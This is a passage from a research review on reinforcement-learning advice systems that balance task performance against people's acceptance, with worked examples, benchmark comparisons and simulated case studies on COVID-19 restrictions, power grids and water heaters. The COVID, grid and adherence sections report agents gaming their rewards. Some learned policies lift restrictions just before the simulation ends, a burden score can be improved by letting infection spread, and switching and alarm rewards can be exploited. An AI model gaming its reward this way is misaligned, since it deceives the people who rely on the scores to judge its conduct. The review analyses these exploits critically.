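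They tested the method on a shop that orders stock under random demand and on a version of the machine problem, with θ̂ converging to 0.7. In both, it earned a higher average reward than ordinary Q-learning or the baseline. When they varied θ, the method beat the baseline only slightly when θ was below 0.5. They report that it beats both alternatives when θ is between 0.5 and 1, but at 1 its update rule is the same as ordinary Q-learning's, so any advantage there must have another cause.

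Refusals also can't be observed when the advice matches the person's habit, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out. In the worked example, an unlucky run of refusals could push θ̂ below 0.5. The algorithm would then recommend the routine action and learn nothing more about adherence unless it occasionally recommended the preparatory step again.

Chen, Li and colleagues build this exploration into UCB-AD, one of their algorithms in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023). It starts by assuming perfect adherence, then plans with the highest adherence that is still plausible given the data. It would keep recommending the preparatory step until refusals made a θ₂ above 0.5 implausible. Adherence can differ by state and recommendation. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that, when only adherence is unknown, the bound on the number of episodes with clearly suboptimal advice grows with the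 square of the episode length, compared with the cube for a comparable general-purpose method.

### The option of giving no advice

Chen and colleagues also let the machine defer, which leaves the person to act out of habit. To discourage needless advice, they subtract a penalty β from the reward for each recommendation. In the worked example with θ at 0.8, the preparatory plan earns 2.4 more reward than the routine action but takes 1.8 recommendations on average, so it is worthwhile only if β is below about 1.33.

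People may find it hard to choose a value for β, so another version uses a budget instead, such as at most three pieces of advice per episode on average. After one exploration phase, the algorithm can compute near-optimal policies for every penalty or budget. This is close to the multi-objective methods described earlier, with task reward and the number of interruptions as the objectives and β as the weight. Like an acceptance floor on the average, the budget can be violated in a single episode.

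The main test is a game modelled on Flappy Bird, in which a bird crosses a 7-by-20 grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. One simulated player chases stars and another avoids walls. Both follow advice with probability 0.9, or 0.7 when the advice is to move up two cells. UCB-AD's total shortfall from the best advice was smaller than a general-purpose algorithm's. The budget method was only marginally better than an existing method at a budget of one, but unlike that method, it could reuse what it had learned for budgets of two to five.

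With β at 0.3, the machine gave the star-chasing player almost no advice in the first part of the map, which has many stars and hardly any walls. It rarely advised the wall-avoiding player in the middle part, where walls dominate. This is sensible, but the researchers set the adherence levels themselves. They used the number of interventions as a proxy for acceptance and did not measure whether anyone found the advice annoying.

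### Adherence that changes

A fixed θ is convenient but hard to believe, and a running average over the whole history responds slowly if θ changes. Suppose workers follow 80 per cent of the first 1,000 recommendations and 40 per cent after that. The estimate falls below 0.5 only after another 3,000 recommendations, and until then the firm keeps giving advice that is worse than the routine. Giving recent responses more weight would help, but it would make the estimate noisier.

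Adherence can depend on what the advice asks for. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), on hepatitis C treatment for patients who also have HIV, replaces a fixed adherence value with a prediction for each treatment, because assuming perfect adherence may lead to poor treatment allocation. Following even good advice can also tire people and make them less likely to follow later advice for a while. In *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025), each completed treatment temporarily raises a quantity x, and the probability of following the next recommendation is e^(−λx). With λ at 0.5, this probability falls from 1 when x is 0 to 0.61 when x is 1.

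Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, separate the effect of being asked from the effect of complying:

next engagement = a × engagement + b (if asked) + c (if followed) + noise

Higher engagement makes adherence more likely. If p is today's probability of adherence, asking changes tomorrow's engagement by b + cp on average, where b reflects the burden of being asked and c the habit that compliance builds. With invented values of b = −0.5 and c = +0.8, asking raises engagement if p is above 0.625 and lowers it if p is below that. The same daily prompt can therefore help one patient form a habit and lead another to disengage.

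Their algorithm learns these parameters for each patient while it chooses treatments. They tested it on synthetic patients based on data from a trial to reduce sitting at work. In the worst cases, its shortfall from the best policy was one-third to one-half that of the next-best method, though simpler methods were good enough for some types of patient. The model assumes the system observes engagement every day through check-ins, which may themselves become a burden.

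Adherence can also vary with trust. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people learn after each problem whether they and the AI were right, then rate their trust from 0 to 10. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) reports that participants' stated trust broadly matched how often they followed advice. These findings support letting past errors affect θ, but don't establish the exact rule.

*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a worker follows a recommendation to rest with probability equal to their current trust. Following it multiplies the worker's health loss by 0.7 and ignoring it multiplies the loss by 1.2, so a loss of 0.2 becomes 0.14 or 0.24. With health and productivity weighted equally, the immediate health benefit of a rest is 0.05 and the productivity loss is 0.10, so an agent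 that considers only the next step would not recommend resting.

An agent that looks further ahead may still recommend a rest, to build trust and prevent later losses. In simulations, a learned long-horizon policy often did better than a planner that looked two steps ahead, though the simpler planner was competitive and sometimes did better. For one type of worker, the planner at first gave no advice and lost the worker's trust. It began recommending rests only after the worker's health had declined.

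The trust rule is debatable. After a recommendation, trust rises if the worker's health loss is at or above a personal threshold and falls if it is below. With a threshold of 0.2, a worker who starts with a health loss of 0.24 and follows the advice ends at 0.168 and trusts the system less, while one who ignores it ends at 0.288 and trusts the system more. Some people may react this way because they conclude that the rest was unnecessary, but others would surely credit the advice for their recovery. Mollabagher and colleagues leave tests with construction workers to future work. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet had warned that any specific rule for updating adherence could be wrong. That warning matters here because the opposite trust rule could favour different advice.

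### When acceptance still needs its own objective

If the only harm from unwelcome advice is that people refuse it, and the model predicts refusals correctly, a separate acceptance objective is redundant and can lead to a worse choice by counting the same loss twice. With θ at 0.55, the preparatory advice is worth 5.275, slightly more than the routine action, and leads to about 0.7 refusals per task. A designer who subtracts one point for each refusal lowers its score to about 4.6 and switches to the routine action, although the 5.275 already included the loss from those refusals.

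Adherence is also a poor reward because an agent can get a perfect score by recommending whatever people would do anyway. Some refusals are also useful. Suppose that after the preparatory step, the worker's own habit yields 20 because the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't. The preparatory advice is then worth 10.6 at an adherence of 0.75 but 10 at full adherence. Training the agent to increase adherence would discard the worker's knowledge.

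A separate objective is necessary when following advice harms people in ways that the performance reward doesn't measure. The ride-hailing drivers, for instance, had reason to accept unwanted requests because they feared removal from the platform. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that raising compliance is always beneficial. This is true of the return in their model, but threats can raise θ just as better advice can. Suppose the preparatory plan gives the firm a reward of 10 but gives a worker who follows it a reward of −6 because of fatigue. The plan still scores higher than the routine action if only performance is counted. With separate rewards for the firm and the worker, the choice is between (10, −6) for the plan and (5, 0) for the routine action.

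Sometimes the designer can add the missing outcome to the model. Mollabagher and colleagues include workers' health alongside productivity, so trust matters only through its effect on compliance. Pulick and colleagues model adherence but not patients dropping out altogether, so they add a penalty for low engagement. If their model included dropout, and dropout were the only concern, the penalty would be unnecessary.

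Adherence models represent only people who can refuse a recommendation. At 412 Food Rescue, a volunteer can turn down a delivery, but an organisation that the matching policy does not select receives no recommendation to reject. Its objection will not appear in θ, so the designer has to ask for its view and include it in the objectives.

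## Benchmark experiments on learning the Pareto front

When acceptance has its own reward, people can choose only among the trade-offs the agent has learned. Training a separate policy for each setting of the weights produces several trade-offs, but it is slow, and no weights yield a policy like C. Researchers have therefore developed other methods, which they compare on benchmarks, standard simulated tasks such as steering a submarine towards treasure or making a robot walk. A program computes every reward in these tasks. None of the tasks has acceptance by people as an objective, though a few include a proxy for it, such as room temperature or waiting time.

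### Scoring a set of policies

Comparing two methods means comparing the sets of policies they produce. The most common measure is again hypervolume, the size of the region a set dominates, here measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. The dispatch policies on the front had (performance, acceptance) scores of A (100, 20), B (90, 50), C (70, 62) and D (60, 80). From a reference point of (0, 0), A covers 100 × 20 = 2,000. B adds a strip 90 wide and 30 high, and D adds one 60 wide and 30 high, for a total of 6,500. C adds only a rectangle 10 wide and 12 high, or 120.

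*Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also reports *expected utility*, which is the highest weighted sum that any policy in the set achieves, averaged over weights spread evenly across all possible values. Policies A, B and D together score 78.75. Adding C leaves this unchanged because C never has the highest weighted sum.

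Suppose one method finds A, B, C and D, while another misses C but finds a new policy F with scores of (97, 40).

| Policies found | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Best performance with acceptance of at least 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 6,500 | 78.75 | 60 (D) |
| A, B, C, D | 6,620 | 78.75 | 70 (C) |
| A, B, D, F | 6,640 | 79.14 | 60 (D) |

The second method scores better on both measures. But if the drivers require an acceptance score of at least 60, F is of no use to them, and the firm has to run D and lose the 10 points of performance it would have kept with C.

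Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, warn that a gain in hypervolume may not significantly change expected utility. Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. If that point were (60, 20), the lowest performance and the lowest acceptance on the front, policies A and D would contribute nothing, even though D has the highest acceptance.

A third measure, *sparsity*, is based on the squared gaps between neighbouring policies, and lower is supposed to be better. C and D alone score 424, while the full front from A to D scores 656. Liu and colleagues point out that a method can get low sparsity by finding only a few similar policies.

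*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that is easier to interpret. The distance between two policies is their difference on the objective where they differ more, and the error is the largest distance from any policy on the front to the closest policy in the learned set. A set without C has an error of 18, because the closest policy to C is D, which differs from it by 10 on performance and 18 on acceptance. This measure does register a missing compromise, but it requires knowing the front or a good estimate of it.

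### One network for all weights

In Envelope Q-learning, a single neural network takes the state and a set of weights as input. For each action, it outputs the expected return for each objective. The agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted sum of these returns and sometimes takes a random action to explore.

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, train this network on stored transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward vector and the next state. They pair each transition with several randomly drawn weights. For weights ω, the target is

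target = reward vector + γ × (the predicted return vector in the next state with the highest sum under ω)

The search for this vector covers all actions and the network's predictions for the other weights in the batch. Suppose that, for a weight of 0.6 on performance, the network predicts C's outcome, but for 0.7 it has already found B's. At 0.6, C's outcome scores 66.8 and B's scores 74, so the target uses B's. An older version, which searches only over actions, would have to find B again for each new weight.

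Training first fits the whole return vector and then gradually shifts to fitting only its weighted sum. Yang and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates converge to the best achievable weighted sum for every set of weights. The experiments only approximate these updates, because the search covers a small batch of weights and the network only estimates the return vector.

The result is one network that produces a policy for any weights a person enters. It cannot produce C, because the search always selects B or D instead.

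Yang and colleagues ran each configuration five times. In one task, the agent descends a binary tree with 64 leaves, each holding a fruit with different amounts of six nutrients. The coverage ratio combines the share of optimal solutions found with the share of found solutions that are optimal. It was 0.987 for the new version and 0.914 for the older one. In a Super Mario game with five objectives, average utility was 321 for the new version and 163 for the older one, but the standard deviations were 147 and 78.

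Another task was a restaurant-booking dialogue that trades success against brevity. Average utility was 2.65, compared with 2.38 for the older version, each with a standard deviation of 0.22. Brevity, measured as the number of turns, is a proxy for acceptance here, and the researchers drew the users' preferences at random.

They also tried to recover hidden weights from a single overall score, which might help with stakeholders who can say how good a day was but not why. They tested this on five Mario variants that each rewarded only one objective, and the method gave the most weight to the correct objective in three of them.

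### Asking for a return

Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) let the user specify a desired return on each objective instead of setting weights for the objectives. The network's inputs are the state, the desired returns, and the number of steps in which to achieve them. For each action, it outputs a confidence that the action will lead to those returns in that number of steps.

Reymond and colleagues train the agent as a classifier. After each episode, they calculate the total reward the agent received from each step to the end. If it received (30, 25) over the last six steps, the action it took at the start of those steps becomes the correct answer to "which action leads to (30, 25) in six steps from here?" This works for bad episodes as well as good ones.

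To improve, PCN picks a non-dominated return from its stored episodes, raises it slightly on one objective, and tries to reach this new target. It adds the new episode to the store and periodically retrains the network. The store has limited room, so PCN discards episodes that are far from the current front and penalises those that closely resemble others.

The user can request C because the method never adds the objectives together. The user asks for (70, 62). If the first job brings (8, 5), this is subtracted to give the network a new target of (62, 57), and the same is done after each step until the episode ends. The subtraction requires a reward after every step, even after training has ended. Vamplew and Foale identified this difficulty for policies that depend on a running total.

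Variation in human reactions causes another problem. Suppose a sequence of jobs usually gets an acceptance score of 62, but one day the driver is in a good mood and gives it 80. PCN stores that day as an example of how to achieve 80. When someone later asks for 80, the agent may assign the same jobs, which usually score 62. Röpke and colleagues note that PCN was designed for deterministic environments, where the same actions always bring the same result.

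The experiments compared PCN with two earlier methods that also try to learn the whole front, using five runs each. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades fuel against the value of treasure, and only PCN recovered all ten solutions on the non-convex front. In Minecart, where the goal is to collect two kinds of ore with a cart while saving fuel, PCN's hypervolume was 198, compared with 124 for both other methods.

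The third task, Crossroad, is closer to dispatch. The agent controls traffic lights at a simulated junction and trades the number of cars that get through against the time cars wait. PCN's hypervolume was 540, compared with 466 and 429. Waiting time is a plausible proxy for how drivers feel about the lights, but the experiment didn't measure drivers' opinions.

### Extending a known set

Liu and colleagues call their method C-MORL, for constrained multi-objective reinforcement learning. It stores separate policies and builds the set in two stages.

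The first stage trains a few policies on fixed weighted sums. For the two-objective robot tasks there are six, with weights of 0, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The second stage selects the extreme policies and those next to the widest gaps. From each, it tries to improve one objective at a time:

maximise the return on one objective, subject to every other return staying at or above β × its current value

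The method adds the new policies to the set, selects again from the widest gaps, and repeats. It outputs the non-dominated policies with their average returns.

This stage can reach C. If the search starts from D with β = 0.75, acceptance must stay at or above 0.75 × 80 = 60, and C is the highest-performing policy that meets this condition. With β = 0.9, the value used in the main experiments, the minimum is 72 and the search stays at D. A neural network can usually change its behaviour in smaller steps than this table allows, so the search would not necessarily get stuck.

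However, the minimum acceptance can fall because each step sets it from the latest policy's returns. With β = 0.9, it can go from 72 to 64.8 and then to 58.3. The rule also requires positive returns. If acceptance were recorded as minus the number of complaints, a policy with ten complaints would have a return of −10 but a minimum of −9, so it would already violate the rule.

The theory gives less reason to expect C. Adjustable penalties can solve a version of the constrained problem exactly, as Liu and colleagues prove, but the proof depends on the best achievable return being a concave function of the minimum levels, which amounts to a front without dents.

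Even if the set contains C, the user might never get it. When someone enters weights, C-MORL returns the stored policy with the highest weighted sum, which will be A, B or D. Instead of entering weights, the firm can apply an acceptance floor to the stored list.

C-MORL had the highest mean hypervolume on all ten benchmarks and the highest mean expected utility on all but Minecart. Some of its leads were large. In a three-objective task with a hopping robot, its hypervolume was 2.29 (standard deviation 0.01), compared with 1.94 (0.05) for the best alternative. On the fruit tree benchmark, the two were effectively tied, at 3.67 (0.14) and 3.66 (0.23). On Minecart, GPI-LS, a weighted-sum method from 2023, had an expected utility of 0.229, compared with 0.212 for C-MORL. Envelope Q-learning had a hypervolume of only 199 on Minecart, compared with 677 for C-MORL.

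Two of the ten benchmarks concern heating in a commercial building with 23 zones, and they include the clearest acceptance proxy in these experiments. One reward measures how closely temperatures match the settings users chose:

comfort = 23 − 0.05 × (sum of the temperature differences over all zones)

The other rewards concern energy cost and sudden changes in power use. C-MORL's expected utility was 1.02, and the next best method's was 0.96. But the comfort reward falls by 0.5 points whether one office is ten degrees too cold or ten offices are each one degree too cold, even though the occupants of the coldest office would surely notice the difference.

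A second version gives each of the three floors its own comfort, cost and power rewards, for a total of nine objectives. A neglected floor would then show up in the results, though a neglected room still might not. Three of the six methods did not finish this version within 100 hours. C-MORL again had the highest hypervolume and expected utility.

### Dividing the search

Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), the method of Röpke and colleagues, tracks where undiscovered policies could still be. It first finds the best policy for each objective separately. It then repeatedly chooses a reference outcome, called a referent, and uses a single-objective solver to look for a policy that beats it on every objective. If the solver finds one, IPRO adds it to the set. If not, IPRO rules out all outcomes better than the referent.

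In the dispatch example, the first stage finds A and D. Performance on the front lies between 60 and 100 and acceptance between 20 and 80, so the first referent is (60, 20). Apart from a small term for breaking ties, the solver maximises the smaller of two scaled gains:

(performance − referent's performance) / 40

(acceptance − referent's acceptance) / 60

For B, these gains are 0.75 and 0.5, so B scores 0.5. C scores 0.25, and A and D score 0, so the solver returns B.

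Any policy still missing must now lie in one of two rectangles. The larger spans performance from 60 to 90 and acceptance from 50 to 80, so the next referent is its lower corner, (60, 50). Only C beats this referent on both objectives, so the solver returns C on IPRO's second request.

The remaining rectangles also limit how far an undiscovered policy on the front could be from the nearest known one. With only A and D, the difference could be up to 40 points on one of the objectives. Finding B lowers the limit to 30, and finding C lowers it to 12. A firm that tolerates an error of 15 could stop after C. Otherwise IPRO checks the three remaining rectangles, finds nothing and closes them.

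Röpke and colleagues prove that the limit never rises and that the search ends after a finite number of requests. With a tolerance of 10, the search in this example takes at most 4 × 6 − 3 × 5 = 9 requests. This maximum grows quickly with more objectives. If a firm had one performance objective and an acceptance objective for each of three groups, and each range were six times the tolerance, the maximum would be 6⁴ − 5⁴ = 671.

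These guarantees require a solver that always gives the right answer. Efficient exact solvers exist for random policies when the environment is known and has finitely many states and actions. The problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies with memory, so no known method is efficient in every case. The experiments therefore used three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, modified to maximise the smaller scaled gain.

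If one of them failed to learn C, IPRO would close the rectangle around C as though no such policy existed. Röpke and colleagues added a procedure that reopens a region when a later result contradicts an earlier one, but without such a result C would remain undiscovered. A firm should be careful about telling its drivers that no better compromise exists when it knows only that a training run didn't find one.

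The experiments used five runs per method. Röpke and colleagues estimated the true front by pooling everything found in any run, so a policy that every method missed doesn't increase any method's error. The table gives the mean error, where lower is better.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | MO-Reacher (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
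| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

IPRO with A2C did well on all three tasks, while each of the older methods did badly on at least one. But the older methods had the lowest error on Minecart, whose designers intended its front to have no dents. IPRO's main drawback is its training time, because it learns one policy per request while the others learn many together. Its implementation also adds the rewards collected so far to the agent's input, so the agent needs acceptance measurements while it is running, as it does with PCN but not with Envelope Q-learning or C-MORL.

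The table also shows how much benchmark results depend on the set-up. Yang and colleagues reported that Envelope Q-learning recovered almost the whole front in Deep Sea Treasure, with a coverage ratio of 0.994, but they had adjusted the treasure values to remove the dents. In the version with dents, it had the largest error of all. On Minecart, Envelope Q-learning tied with GPI-LS in the table but was far behind it in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, who used different measures.

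### Following the front

*Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Che and colleagues, August 2025) presents a method that starts at the ends of the front and works inwards. It first trains the best policy for each objective. From A, the method would take some learning steps that raise acceptance without regard to performance, then some that raise both, and save the result if no other policy dominates it. It would repeat this to move along the front, and do the same from D in the opposite direction.

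It then looks for the widest gap. If the gap is between B and D, the method trains a new policy towards (90, 80), which combines the better score of each. No policy reaches this target, but it determines the weights. A policy at (45, 60) would have to double its performance and raise its acceptance by a third, so the weights are 0.6 for performance and 0.4 for acceptance. The method recalculates them after every training episode. Once it has found a policy in the gap, it tracks the front from there as well.

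Because the weights keep changing, the search might settle on C or on a policy that is not on the front. The method looks for policies where no small change improves every objective at once. Every policy on the front has this property, but some others do too.

Zhao and colleagues compared front tracking with two methods that evolve a large population of policies, on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each. With TD7, a recent learning algorithm that reuses stored experience, front tracking had a higher hypervolume in every task where a comparison was possible and needed 78 per cent fewer interactions on average.

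Much of this gain seems to come from TD7. The two rival methods used PPO, and front tracking with PPO had a higher hypervolume than both in only three of six tasks. In the Ant task, it scored 0.43, compared with 0.68 and 0.87 for the rivals and 7.14 for front tracking with TD7. The saving in interactions is more convincing, since even the PPO version used 67 per cent fewer interactions.

Newer methods have largely superseded Envelope Q-learning and PCN. C-MORL has beaten Envelope Q-learning on most measures, and IPRO does at least as well as PCN when paired with a suitable learning algorithm. It is less clear which of the newer methods is best. Zhao and colleagues did not test front tracking against C-MORL or IPRO, and their hypervolumes cannot be compared with those of Liu and colleagues because the robot tasks differ.

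### When the second reward comes from people

Most of these tasks trade one physical quantity against another, such as a robot's speed against its energy use. In the Ant task, the two objectives are the robot's speeds along two axes. The simulator reports both exactly after every step. If drivers' acceptance could be measured as exactly and as often, there is no obvious reason the same algorithms would not find the trade-offs between acceptance and performance.

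The amount of data alone makes this unrealistic. The shortest training by Zhao and colleagues took 3.8 million interactions. A firm whose 500 drivers each rated ten jobs a day would need 760 days to collect that many ratings, and by then many of the drivers would have left or changed their minds. The firm would need more than 21 years to match the training for the three-objective hopping robot.

So a firm would have to train against a model that predicts the drivers' answers, and the benchmark measures cannot reveal errors in that model. Suppose the model overestimates B's acceptance by ten points, scoring it 60 instead of 50. The hypervolume of A, B, C and D then rises from 6,620 to 6,820. With an acceptance floor of 60, the firm would choose B, because it appears to meet the floor and performs 20 points better than C. The drivers would then get a policy ten points below the acceptance level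 they were promised.

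## Simulated case studies with a stand-in for acceptance

A simulator can supply as many ratings as training requires if a formula calculates them. Researchers have written these formulas for epidemics, power grids and homes, using quantities such as missed social contacts or the temperature of a water tank. The results below therefore concern proxies for acceptance, not people's actual acceptance, and the climate study has no such proxy among its objectives.

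### Restrictions during an epidemic

When Belgium's first COVID-19 lockdown ended on 4 May 2020, the government had to decide how quickly to reopen workplaces, schools and leisure venues. In *Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning*, Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make this decision in a simulator. The simulator divides the population into ten age groups, whose members move between stages such as uninfected, infectious, in hospital and recovered. Epidemiologists had fitted the underlying model to Belgian hospital data and used it to compare strategies for lifting the lockdown. Each week until the end of August, the agent sets the share of normal contacts allowed at work (including transport), at school and in leisure time.

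The first reward is minus the number of new hospitalisations, or minus the number of new infections in a second version. The other reward is the acceptance proxy, which measures missed contacts:

burden reward = Σ (Ĉ − C)ᵢⱼ SᵢSⱼ + Σ (Ĉ − C)ᵢⱼ RᵢRⱼ

Here C is the usual rate of contact between age groups i and j, and Ĉ is the rate under the restrictions. S is the number of people in a group who have not caught the virus, and R is the number who have recovered. Restrictions make Ĉ − C negative, so the reward falls as people miss more contacts.

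The learning method was a version of Pareto Conditioned Networks that outputs three contact levels instead of choosing from a list of actions. It found more than 100 policies, which Reymond and colleagues compared with 100 fixed policies that each keep one level of restriction throughout. In the middle of the front, a learned policy could avoid more than 20,000 hospitalisations compared with a fixed policy that imposed the same burden, because it eased restrictions when this did least harm. About 80 of the 140 policies they plot start by continuing the lockdown and differ only in when and how fast they relax it, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

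The burden formula counts pairs of people who are both uninfected or both recovered, but not pairs with one of each. If half of every age group has recovered and the other half is uninfected, the same restrictions produce half the measured burden they would if everyone were uninfected (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5). The agent can therefore improve the burden score by letting the virus spread, even though people presumably miss their friends just as much.

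The simulator also assumes that compliance with a new measure grows along a fixed curve over time, whether people support the rules or resent them. Loss of acceptance therefore can't cause more infections in the simulation. An adherence model like those described earlier would remove this assumption.

Some policies exploited the end of the simulation by lifting restrictions before the epidemic had died out. Hospitalisations began to rise just as the simulated summer ended, so the total stayed low. Other policies had similar rewards but did not do this. Two policies can share a point on the front and still leave the country in very different conditions in September. Reymond and colleagues noticed the exploit because infections, which rise before hospitalisations, were already high. They ask public health experts to interpret the results carefully, and suggest replacing missed contacts with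 a fuller account of costs and benefits for different stakeholders.

An earlier framework, which Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, demonstrated on COVID-19 in China, leaves the burden to local experts. They assign a cost to each level of restriction, which may reflect regional economic conditions. The agent minimises

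new infections + ω × cost of the restrictions

for a range of weights ω. Before each decision, policymakers see the predicted results with margins of uncertainty and choose among them. This gives a person the choice of weight. But the cost depends only on the current level of restriction, so the third month of school closures costs the same as the first. Many parents would disagree.

### Operators of electricity grids

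In a power grid, the people who must accept the agent's decisions are the control-room operators. Changing the connections inside a substation can relieve an overloaded line by rerouting the current. Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained agents to do this on a simulated network with five substations. Each episode runs in five-minute steps for up to a week and ends early if the grid fails.

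The agent receives three rewards. The first adds up the squared spare capacity of all the lines:

line reward = Σ (limit − current)², with zero for an overloaded line

The second reward depends on how many substations differ from their default layout. It is positive if none do, slightly negative up to a threshold, and more negative beyond it. The third reward follows the same pattern for the number of switching actions so far in the current hour or day. Lautenbacher and colleagues say it reflects wear on equipment and effort for operators, so it is the stand-in for acceptance.

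Their method trains one policy at a time on a weighted sum of the objectives and uses the results to choose the next weights. In the dispatch example, it would first find A and D, the best policies for each single objective. These two tie when the weight on performance is 0.6, so the method is most likely to find a better policy there. Training with that weight finds B. The method then tries 0.75 and 0.5, the weights at which B ties with A and D respectively. Neither produces a new policy, so the method never finds C.

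On the grid, this search had a mean hypervolume of 44.6, compared with 37.4 for randomly chosen weights. The standard deviations were 27 and 32, so the difference is only weak evidence that the search does better. Its advantage was clearer on two other measures, as the learned sets had half the sparsity of those from random weights and came closer to the best front found in any run.

The most prominent claim in the abstract and conclusion is about reliability. From each set of policies, Lautenbacher and colleagues picked the one that kept the grid running longest, excluding those trained on a single objective, and compared it with a policy trained only on line loading. The figures are percentages of the full week, and the differences are recalculated.

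| Condition | Multi-objective | Single-objective | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 94.83 | 82.66 | 12.17 |
| 75% of training | 90.44 | 84.95 | 5.49 |
| 50% of training | 95.27 | 73.39 | 21.88 |
| Up to two line disconnections a day | 97.68 | 58.61 | 39.07 |
| Up to four line disconnections a day | 90.33 | 66.47 | 23.86 |

The "22%" improvement reported at half the training steps is the 21.88 in the third row, which is a difference in percentage points. Episodes were about 30 per cent longer than under the single-objective policy. For full training, the paper prints a difference of 10.17, which doesn't match its own figures.

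A better reason for caution than the arithmetic is that the multi-objective result is the best of several policies, while the single-objective policy wasn't selected from a set. "Half the training" also applies to each policy separately. A set needs at least four training runs, three for the single objectives and one for a mixture, so it takes at least twice as much training in total as one fully trained policy. Some of the results are also hard to believe as they stand. The multi-objective policy does slightly better with half the training than with all of it, and the single-objective policy survives longer with four disconnections a day than with two. There were only two test scenarios, so much of this may be noise. Lautenbacher and colleagues also warn that five substations don't reflect the complexity of a real grid.

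The switching reward is also easy to exploit. If the count resets at midnight, a switch at one minute past midnight lowers the reward at every step for the rest of the day, while a switch five minutes before midnight lowers it only once. Once the count has passed the upper threshold, more switches that day don't lower the reward any further. An agent could therefore delay its switches and make them in a burst late in the evening, which the night shift would probably dislike.

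The competition in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) included the operator more directly. Entrants wrote agents that control part of a larger grid and warn a simulated operator when they expect to fail. The operator has an "attention budget" of at most three units, which recovers at 1.5 units a day. Each alarm uses one unit, and an agent can't send an alarm when less than one unit is left.

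A week without a blackout earns 100 alarm points. If there is a blackout, a warning 35 minutes ahead earns up to 100 points, falling to zero at 10 minutes (too late to act) and at 60 minutes (too vague). Naming the wrong region costs a third of the points, and a blackout without a valid warning scores −200. The final score combines the alarms with the cost of running the grid:

score = 0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operating score

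The organisers fixed these weights, so the competition produced a ranking and no Pareto front. The winning agent avoided a blackout in 16 of 24 simulated weeks and gave a valid warning in five of the other eight. The runner-up also avoided a blackout in 16 weeks and gave four valid warnings. Marot and colleagues conclude that neither agent is trustworthy enough yet. In two of the failures, the last alarm was well timed partly because the agents had no budget left to send another.

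This model of attention treats a useful alarm and a false one alike. An agent that avoids blackouts for a week can send about ten false alarms and still get all 100 points, though a real operator would probably have stopped listening by then. Nobody in the simulation reacts to alarms, so a good warning never prevents a blackout.

The organisers also ran some simple agents of their own. One that took no action but had a reasonable alarm rule gave successful warnings in 21 of 24 scenarios, while an expert agent with the same rule did so in 13. Passive agents fail in predictable ways, so a score based only on warnings would favour them. The weight on operating performance guards against this. Marot and colleagues also checked whether any of the leading agents had deliberately let the grid fail after sending an alarm, and found no sign of it.

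### Hot water and household devices

Household studies can use a proxy closer to daily experience. Ibrahim, Lecoeuche and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Deep Q-Networks for Domestic Hot Water Systems Control*, simulated a 200-litre electric water heater. Every hour, the agent decides to heat for 0, 20, 40 or 60 minutes. Electricity costs €0.147 per kilowatt-hour off-peak and €0.184 at peak times, and the heater draws 2.2 kilowatts:

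cost reward = −(minutes / 60) × 2.2 × price

comfort reward = 0 if the water is at or above the preferred temperature, −10 otherwise

A neural network estimates the future value of each reward separately, and the agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of these estimates. Ibrahim and colleagues trained six agents with different weights and tested them on twelve weeks of hot-water use recorded from five real heaters. They compared the agents with a rule that keeps the tank at 62 to 65 °C.

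The paper reports its main cost saving as "from 10.24 %" in the abstract, "up to 10.24 %" in the conclusion, and 10.42 per cent on average, with a maximum of 10.82 per cent, in the results. The agent with a comfort weight of 0.65 achieved the 10.42 per cent average but used only 3.5 per cent less energy, because most of the cost saving came from heating when electricity was cheaper. Its water was warm enough 99.9 per cent of the time.

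That percentage covers every hour, including those when everyone is asleep. Ibrahim and colleagues also counted how often someone drew water that was too cold:

| Weight on comfort | Cold draws in twelve weeks | Energy saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 2.03 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 3.52 |
| 0.55 | 8 | 7.35 |
| 0.45 | 27.2 | 7.10 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 7.78 |
| 0.25 | 99.4 | 8.74 |

The last agent delivered cold water more than once a day, even though its tank was warm enough more than 90 per cent of the time. The reward doesn't depend on when the water is cold or how cold it is. One cold hour during the morning shower lowers the reward less than two cold hours in the middle of the night, and water one degree too cool lowers it as much as water twenty degrees too cool. The count of cold draws is a much better proxy for acceptance, and the agent could have learned from it.

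The front is only an estimate, since the researchers had no exact solution to compare it with. They also acknowledge that the user's preferences must be known before training and that the simulator holds some conditions constant, such as the temperature of the incoming water.

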